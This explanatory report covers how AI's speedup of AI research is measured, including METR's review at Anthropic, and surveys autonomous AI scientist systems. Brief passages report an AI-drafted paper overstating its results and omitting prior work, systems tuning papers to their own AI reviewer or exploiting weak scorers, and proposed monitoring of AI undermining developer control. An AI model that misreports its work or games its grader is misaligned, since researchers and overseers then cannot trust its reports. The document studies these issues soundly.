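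The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, which came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

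The new date is based on several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028. Another estimate uses only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress as much as METR's figures imply, and their median date is February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speedup in May 2026 makes that date later.

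The simple extrapolations assume that a trend of about a year will continue, and the self-reports may be too optimistic. Choosing only the simulations that match METR's estimate is also risky. The model gave that estimate less than a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

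In the median simulation that matched the speedup, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations AI designed were useful, although METR tested public models and companies may have better ones. If AI's taste is worse than the simulations imply, more of the speedup must have come from faster coding. Faster coding helps less as experiments use up the available chips, so the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive later than the new forecast.

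## Measuring how much AI speeds up research

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026 because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. "Twice as fast" can describe a programmer, a company's code output, a benchmark score or a whole field of research, and these rarely speed up by the same amount.

### What a speedup multiplier compares

The research speedup multiplier is the rate of research progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. At a multiplier of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years without AI.

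Productivity uplift is how much more output one worker produces with AI. A researcher who used to prepare two experiments a month and now prepares six has an uplift of 3. If the company has only enough chips to run three of the six, it runs only 1.5 times as many experiments as before. The volume of output, such as lines of code, is an even less direct measure of research speed, because the extra code may be padded or barely useful.

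Benchmark scores measure progress more directly, but they can rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI help, such as more chips or a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and checked which best predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such models can make scores rise faster even if people did all the research behind them.

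The multiplier is hard to measure because it depends on the rate of research without AI, and no leading company works without AI any more. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as the number of weeks a company would need, without AI help, to improve its algorithms as much as it now does in one week. The comparison assumes that the company adds little computing power in either case. In the exact version of the definition, the "humans only" company can still use AI made in 2024 or earlier.

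One week of research with a superhuman coder, which has a multiplier of 5, is therefore equivalent to five weeks without one. The later milestones have multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, which make a week equivalent to almost six months, almost five years and about 38 years, respectively. The multiplier of 25, for a superhuman AI researcher, comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios, so it is an informed opinion about systems nobody had seen.

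### Amdahl's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, yet they give it a multiplier of only 5. The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job much less.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and coding takes a share p of it. If AI makes coding s times as fast, coding takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so:

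speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other half would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Instant coding |
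|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

By this formula, coding would have to be about 81% of the work for a 100-fold gain to make research 5 times as fast. The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a company runs many projects at once and can change its priorities. When code takes almost no effort to write, it makes sense to favour projects that need a lot of code and few chips.

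### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

An eightfold increase in code doesn't fit the simplest version of Amdahl's law. If half the work was coding and every project still needed the same amount of code, engineers could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. To write eight times as much, they must be producing at least four times as much code for the same amount of other work. Either the extra code usefully replaces some of that other work, or much of it has little value.

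Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code increases a researcher's total output. Kwa works at METR, but the estimate is a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. In the simplest model, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. This gives the two equal weight, which is reasonable if researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

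That answer barely changes if code is a poorer substitute for other work. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, so to produce eight times as much code they would need to be far more productive per hour of coding. For example, they might code 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it. They would spend the saved hours on other work, and total output would rise by about 2.7 times.

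Long-winded code is a bigger problem. When METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on programming tasks in early 2025, developers wrote more lines with it, probably between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many. With a middle value of 1.8, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6.

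Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from terse human code to wordier AI code can't explain much of it. This is a fair point about wordiness, but it doesn't address the worry that the extra code may have low value. When code becomes easier to produce, people produce more of it, including code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

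Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The research speedup multiplier would be smaller, because research also needs computing power. Greenblatt has suggested weighting labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45. With those weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8 to the power of 0.55), and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

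### What staff say about themselves

Anthropic's employees have given higher figures than Kwa, with a median estimate that AI had multiplied their output by four. By Amdahl's law, this requires AI to have sped up at least three-quarters of their work, so coding agents alone couldn't quadruple the output of someone who used to code for half the day. By November 2026, Cotra was reporting informal estimates from Anthropic's staff that AI had multiplied their output by about 12, which would require it to speed up at least 92% of their work.

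Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, and criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6, the model the report covered, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this mainly on other evidence, including its own tests.

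OpenAI instead measures how much work agents do for each day of human work, and reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Adding the human day to get 4.1 does not give the speedup in research, because an agent-workday may not be worth a human one. If it counts the hours an agent runs, it includes time spent stuck or going in the wrong direction. If it counts the hours a person would have needed, it includes work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Either way, people spend some of their workday instructing agents and checking their results, and progress may still be limited by the same supply of chips.

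### Testing developers instead of asking them

The main evidence against relying on self-reports is METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20%.

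The developers used tools from early 2025, some had little practice with them, and people who know a program well have less to gain from help. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect at an AI company in late 2026. The developers' mistaken self-assessments are harder to dismiss. If people can mistake a 19% slowdown for a 20% speedup, a survey can easily be off by a large factor in either direction.

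METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR (2026) thinks the true effect was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others did not submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people, but it attributes their reluctance mostly to higher expectations of AI.

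This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much AI raises productivity on separate tasks, not how much faster a company's research advances.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR approached that larger question by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then investigating why. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staff numbers, computing power and training. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own forecasts. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models for the work.

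The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's headline estimate, a doubling on well-specified tasks, has a wider range of 1.3 to 3 because the result also depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

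Another problem with any index of this kind is that twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the best models get nearly everything right), so the top of the scale depends on fewer and fewer questions.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Eighty percent of a 90% increase is 72%, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI was speeding up progress mainly by helping people. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though Anthropic's researchers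 saw early signs that it might soon.

### The missing evidence

Readers can't check the 80% figure because METR's reasons for it are part of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR could say that material was redacted and which of its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

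That is a plausible reason, and Anthropic did let outsiders in when it didn't have to. But it means the most important claim, that AI is the cause, depends on trusting METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some complications METR disclosed. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

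METR does not seem to have set out to find this result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, since people at the AI companies had been saying for some time that things were speeding up.

### One jump or a faster trend?

The most natural alternative explanation is that Anthropic built a bigger model. Claude Mythos is larger than the earlier Opus models, and it scored much higher. If scores jumped once when Mythos arrived and then kept rising at the old rate, a straight line through the recent points would still look steeper. The jump would then be a one-time gain from size, and there would be no reason to expect progress to be just as fast over the next year.

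This reading is hard to rule out with public models alone. But METR's data also included unreleased Anthropic models, and their scores kept rising faster than the old trend after the jump. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

But a jump and a faster trend can both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the points quite well. Only a few points come after the jump, so it is hard to say which description is better. If both are real, the acceleration is sizeable but clearly less than a doubling.

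A few more models should help settle this. If the jump explains most of the change, new models' scores will fall below METR's line within months.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers. Cotra works backwards through three steps.

First, progress comes from both better software and growth in training compute, and AI had not sped up the growth in compute. Software would therefore have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

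Second, software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power doesn't change, the speedup equals the square root of the labour uplift. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the uplift from AI must be larger than it was at the start just to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that it must be about 10 times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten working days in one. That would help much more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people who have to coordinate get less than ten times as much done as one person.

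Her figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, which gives some support to both. But it is nearly three times the uplift of 3.5 that a doubling would require under Greenblatt's weights. Most of the difference comes from her first and third steps, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out because it converts labour directly into research speed at one moment. So a benchmark result alone isn't enough to estimate, even to within a factor of about three, how productive the researchers have become.

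### Other things a company could count

Each measure can mislead, so it helps to use several with different flaws. Chan and colleagues, who divided AI R&D into steps, also proposed 14 metrics for tracking its automation. Some are familiar, such as benchmark tests, staff surveys and randomised trials that compare people with AI, while others come from a company's ordinary records.

One of these is how researchers spend their time. It would help directly with Kwa's problem, because the share of time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would show how easily extra code replaces other work. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of people. If that share rises while the number of researchers falls and progress continues, machines have probably taken over some of the work. The share could also rise just because chips got more expensive,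 so Chan and colleagues want companies to track the number of researchers too.

They are just as interested in whether people can still oversee research that AI does. So they suggest recording how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems are allowed to do, and any incidents in which AI undermines its developers' control. Companies could also recheck finished work and count the errors that reviewers missed. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers missed more of its errors, that would be worrying even if neither number looked alarming alone.

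Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it does other research. One relevant metric, which they consider fairly easy to collect, is how a company divides its computing power. METR had planned to check Anthropic's split between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. Because such numbers are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

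### Speedups in company safety policies

AI companies have written speedups into their safety policies, so these measurements can have practical consequences. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. The "High" level describes a productivity uplift. A model reaches it if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level is closer to a research speedup multiplier of 5. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and this pace is sustained for several months.

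Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its threshold. The February 2025 version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This wording is less likely to set the threshold at the wrong level, but it is also more difficult to enforce.

According to Cotra's summary of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's doubling threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more computing power or some other input.

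The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its best estimate was slightly under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

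METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

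The policy's wording supports her view, because a doubling would count even if Anthropic only expects it, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Her view is weaker on the baseline, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, whereas METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that progress in those months might have been unusually slow.

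## Autonomous AI scientists and narrow scientific tools

METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by helping people. Other developers are trying to build systems that carry out research themselves. AI systems for science differ in breadth (how many subjects they can work on) and autonomy (how much of the research they do without people). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does one step of research in one subject. A robot that plans and runs its own yeast experiments is also narrow, but it does nearly every step itself.

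In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who led the work on the first robot scientist, grades autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 1 system does one bounded task. A level 2 system links several tasks, but people intervene repeatedly. A level 3 system chooses and runs experiments on a question that people have set. A level 4 system sets its own smaller questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system decides which problems matter. The scale doesn't measure quality, so a level 5 system could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

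### From DENDRAL to Adam

Researchers at Stanford began work in the 1960s on DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs a molecule's fragments. DENDRAL combined rules written by chemists with a search through possible structures and reached expert level at this one task.

BACON, a later program, looked for laws in tables of numbers. It tried simple combinations of the quantities, such as ratios and products, until one stayed constant. Given measurements of the voltage and current in a wire, for example, such a program can find that their ratio is constant, which is Ohm's law. But people had already chosen what to measure and taken the measurements.

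Adam, the robot that King's team built in the 2000s, studied yeast genes and made its own measurements. It stored background biology and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would help distinguish between the hypotheses, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such a cycle. Its successor, Eve, used a similar cycle to screen possible drugs. Adam was already at about level 3, but it could investigate only one kind of question. Language models have since made it much easier to build systems that cover many subjects.

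### Program search with an automatic scorer

Google DeepMind's FunSearch works on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to score. As Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, a person first writes a program that scores answers, and usually the outline of a solution with one crucial function left to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

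1. It picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. A computer runs the new program and scores the result, or discards the program if it fails.
4. FunSearch stores the programs that work in several separate groups. From time to time it replaces the worst half of the groups with copies of the best programs from the others.

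Keeping the groups separate stops the search from settling too early on one idea. The search can work even if the language model is wrong most of the time, because the scorer throws out its mistakes. FunSearch needed about a million attempts to get its published results. One result was on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the winning program and used it to improve on the program's result.

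FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of attempts. It often evolves programs that search for an answer instead of programs that produce one directly. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best answer so far, so one slow call to a language model can lead to millions of quick trials. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. Google DeepMind (2025) also used AlphaEvolve to train its language models more efficiently, including the ones AlphaEvolve runs on, which is a small example of the software loop.

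People still have to state the problem and write the scorer. For the mathematical problems, this usually took a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and scoring rules that would lead to valid solutions.

Expert advice also makes a large difference. In one geometry problem that called for the smallest possible set of points, AlphaEvolve at first found only fairly large sets. When the mathematicians told it how small a set could be, but not how to build one, it eventually found sets of about that size.

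The weak point of this design is the scorer. If it checks a condition only at selected points, AlphaEvolve may find an answer that breaks the condition everywhere in between. Georgiev and colleagues also think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight. King's examples of level 1 include optimising a specified function, so AlphaEvolve arguably belongs at level 1 even though it can run for thousands of rounds without anyone watching.

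### Agents that propose and rank hypotheses

Answers to many questions in biology can't be scored quickly, so Google's Co-Scientist has language models criticise each other's ideas instead. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints. One agent then proposes hypotheses, and another searches the literature to check whether they are plausible and new. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate. Each win raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, a measure from chess, and beating a higher-rated hypothesis raises it more. Other agents improve the leading hypotheses and summarise recurring criticisms, and the cycle starts again.

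A high rating shows that a language model found the hypothesis convincing, not that the hypothesis is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that debates and tournaments all "reduce to one model grading another". In Co-Scientist's own results, its ratings rose steadily with more computing time and ended up well above those of other AI models. But when human experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 research goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, close to the 2.5 that each system would have averaged if ranked at random.

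People also did much of the selection before any laboratory test. For one type of leukaemia, cancer specialists chose five drugs to test from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked suggestions of existing drugs, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. That success rate reflects both the specialists' choices and the system's ranking. Because people chose the goal, picked the candidates and ran the experiments, Co-Scientist fits level 2.

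### From an idea to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, covers every step of a machine-learning project. The user names a subfield, and a language model builds a list of ideas and drops any too close to published work. It writes code and runs experiments, trying several versions at each stage and carrying the best one forward. It then writes a paper from its notes and graphs, and an AI reviewer scores the result.

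In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of these papers to a conference workshop with the organisers' consent. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Nobody had edited the papers, but people had picked the most promising outputs at every stage, so the three were better than the system's typical papers. Common faults included naive ideas, code that didn't do what the paper described, and inaccurate citations.

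The AI reviewer is less reliable than human reviewers at rejecting weak papers. On papers from 2025, its average success rate across accepted and rejected papers was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier study. But it accepted about 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. A system that uses such a reviewer to judge its own work could let a lot of weak research through.

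Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, works mainly on biology. It reads the literature, proposes hypotheses and experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) call this "semi-autonomous", because the system automates the intellectual steps but not the laboratory work.

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes an objective and a dataset from a person, then analyses data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. Earlier agents tended to lose coherence after a limited number of actions, so all of Kosmos's agents share a structured record of what they have found. According to *Kosmos* (2025), an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Scientists who worked with it reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested. But Kosmos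 can't collect new data, so a longer run won't help if the dataset lacks a crucial measurement.

### How much the systems of 2026 do alone

Google's ScientistTwo does the most without human help. Given a problem from a published paper, it reproduces the existing method, lists its limitations and proposes ways to overcome them. It tests each idea on a small part of the data before running a full experiment. It then removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which ones matter, writes a paper and runs extra experiments in response to AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system beat the published method on 86 of 107 papers without human intervention, with an average improvement of about 25%.

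This is a much stronger result than one workshop paper. But when a system starts from a published paper, other researchers have already found a worthwhile problem and decided how to measure progress on it. AI reviewers also gave ScientistTwo's papers higher marks than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. Those marks are weaker evidence than the measured improvements, because the system revises its papers to satisfy its own AI reviewer.

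Sakana's newest system, the Agentic Scientist, can work alone or with people. One agent writes down a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, along with a checklist for a valid test, and another agent runs the test. In one solo project, the system tried to improve a method that converts documents into small add-ons for a language model, which let the model answer questions without rereading the text. People had set the data and the scoring for the test, which was to recall one number from a long text that contained up to four. Most of the system's ideas never got above 52% accuracy. Then it tried selecting the add-on most relevant to each question, and after some further changes accuracy reached 98%. When the same system ran on a different language model, accuracy stayed below 50%.

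People did considerably more for a paper on an unusual way of training neural networks, which an artificial-life conference accepted in 2026. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Agentic Scientist* that researchers chose the direction and the benchmarks, set rules for what counted as a valid method, and moved the best version to a new kind of task. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the manuscript and deleted 10.7%. The edits mattered more than those percentages suggest, because the draft had stated that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one when the results showed that the two were about equal, and it had left out the original work on the method.

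Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents still have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to pursue small improvements. In August 2026, King similarly judged that no system yet had the breadth, depth and independence of a first-rate scientist, and that systems rarely decided for themselves which problems were important.

### Robots for the laboratory work

Sakana's systems run all their experiments on computers, so they can't do the physical work in fields such as chemistry and biology. In a self-driving laboratory, a program selects an experiment and sends instructions to robots, which carry it out. The program then uses the results to choose the next experiment. Researchers have built such laboratories to make new materials and to design and test proteins. These laboratories usually search among options that people have defined.

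Google has tested an AI agent that runs a liquid-handling robot, as Zhang (2026) reports in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The software keeps a digital copy of the workbench that tracks the position of the robot arm, the amount of liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before each run, it checks for problems such as collisions or drawing liquid from an empty well. In one search involving the protein myoglobin, a molecule seemed better in early results, but control experiments showed that it didn't really recognise its target. The agent therefore changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot.

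Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated Eve with language models. Eve now identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with "minimal human intervention", according to Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. Robots also need maintenance, which graduate students can do remotely, according to the headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

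Even with a perfect robot, feedback would be slower in biology than in mathematics. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that checking an answer in mathematics can cost almost nothing, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information. If a laboratory could run 1,000 tests at once and each took a day, the million attempts that FunSearch needed would take almost three years.

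### Many bounded services instead of one general agent

Existing systems are good at different parts of research, so combining them might automate all of it. Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that automated R&D is the most direct path to explosive progress in AI and doesn't depend on a general agent. Developers can build an AI service for each task in research and development. Once services can do the tasks involved in developing AI, they can help produce more services, including ones for tasks that people still do. Together, the services could eventually do any task, although none would need to be general or have long-term goals of its own.

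Georgiev and colleagues built a small chain of this kind. AlphaEvolve found a pattern in a geometry problem, a second system, Deep Think, proved it correct, and a third, AlphaProof, converted the proof into a form that a computer could check. The whole chain worked in three dimensions, but the proof in four dimensions involved harder mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. They had also chosen the problem and decided when to use each system.

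In Drexler's proposal, as with a hundred narrow tools managed by humans, the people who connect the services become the bottleneck. King likewise thinks that the main components of research can already be automated and that the central problem is now integrating them.

Drexler's proposal could answer this by treating coordination as another task with its own service. Co-Scientist already has a supervisor agent that assigns work to its other agents, and ScientistTwo manages a whole project. With such systems, people do less within each project but still choose the projects. A service that could also choose projects, and manage any it chose, would be hard to distinguish from a general agent, even if it had a fixed budget and no goals beyond its current job.

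Developers have also built these services on general models, though the word "service" might suggest separate, specialized systems. Co-Scientist's agents are all one general language model with different instructions. Lange and colleagues found that changing the underlying model affected paper quality, as scored by an AI reviewer, more than changing the software around it. Drexler may still be right that research can be divided into bounded jobs, but giving many jobs to one general model seems easier than building a separate system for each.

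### Which designs could become PASTA or powerful AI

None of these systems meets either definition. The levels below are rough placements on King's scale.

| System | Level | Breadth | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 1 | Problems with an automatic scorer | The problem, the scorer and advice |
| Co-Scientist | 2 | Many sciences, tested mostly in biomedicine | The goal, the choice of hypotheses and the experiments |
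| Adam | 3 | Yeast genes | The question and the equipment |
| ScientistTwo | 3 to 4 | Mostly computer-based research | The problem and a published method to beat |

Running AlphaEvolve faster would not turn it into PASTA, because someone would still have to write the scorers. It could be one part of PASTA, since Karnofsky allows PASTA to be a collection of systems. Drexler's services would qualify as PASTA once they included coordination, problem selection and laboratory robots. They might still not be powerful AI, which must also be able to write excellent novels and do any remote task better than the most capable people.

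A system like ScientistTwo could develop in the opposite direction. If it met Amodei's conditions, it would count as powerful AI even without laboratory robots, but it would need them to count as PASTA.

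## Judging a discovery by novelty, significance and autonomy

Because the 0-to-5 scale measures only autonomy, King wants other qualities reported separately, including how often a system makes mistakes and how much its discoveries matter. Anyone betting on AI making a discovery has to define all of these, and what counts as new, in advance and clearly enough that strangers could settle the bet years later.

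In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao predicts that AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense and with some human supervision, with some success rate and some level of quality. Almost everyone could accept this prediction because it leaves these details undefined, but disagreements start when someone replaces each "some" with a number or a name.

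### Correct answers to the right question

A result must be correct before it can count as a discovery. In mathematics, a formal proof establishes correctness because a program such as Lean checks every step. In other sciences, the nearest equivalent is replication. For example, if a second laboratory made the sodium-lithium battery compound and measured the same conductivity, there would be much less reason to doubt the finding.

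But a correct proof can answer the wrong question. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, tried 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, all listed as open on a public website. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could judge 200 of these and found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them solved a version of the problem that Erdős clearly hadn't meant, often a trivial one. Lean would accept a proof of the trivial version too, so the organisers of a bet should publish the exact formal statement before anyone starts work.

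### Novelty

A result is new if nobody had made it public before the AI produced it. By this standard, only four of Aletheia's 13 remaining answers were new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution. In the other four it seemed to have worked out its own solution, but people then found an earlier one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of these problems had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered another, and its authors apparently didn't realise they had solved an Erdős problem.

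The fact that a problem is listed as open is weak evidence that a solution to it is new. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) names ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the Erdős Problems website had missed. Finding existing solutions is useful, but it doesn't count as discovery. Since nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists, a bet on whether a solution is new needs a deadline for finding an earlier one.

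An AI may also reproduce a solution it absorbed during training without citing it, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". One safeguard is to check that the model's training data ends before the problem was solved. For its benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, Epoch AI checked that the training data of every model it had tested ended before anyone solved any of the problems.

A new method is harder to define than a new result. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American. So bets are easier to settle if they require only a new result.

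### Significance

A result is significant if experts in its field consider it important. Outsiders often can't tell a major advance from a trivial result, even when they know the proof is correct, so they tend to rely on publicity. Feng and colleagues warn that publicity is unreliable because AI companies gain from exaggerating, and mathematicians can get more attention by overstating how much AI contributed to their work. Waiting to see how later generations judge a result, or whether it wins a Nobel Prize, could take decades.

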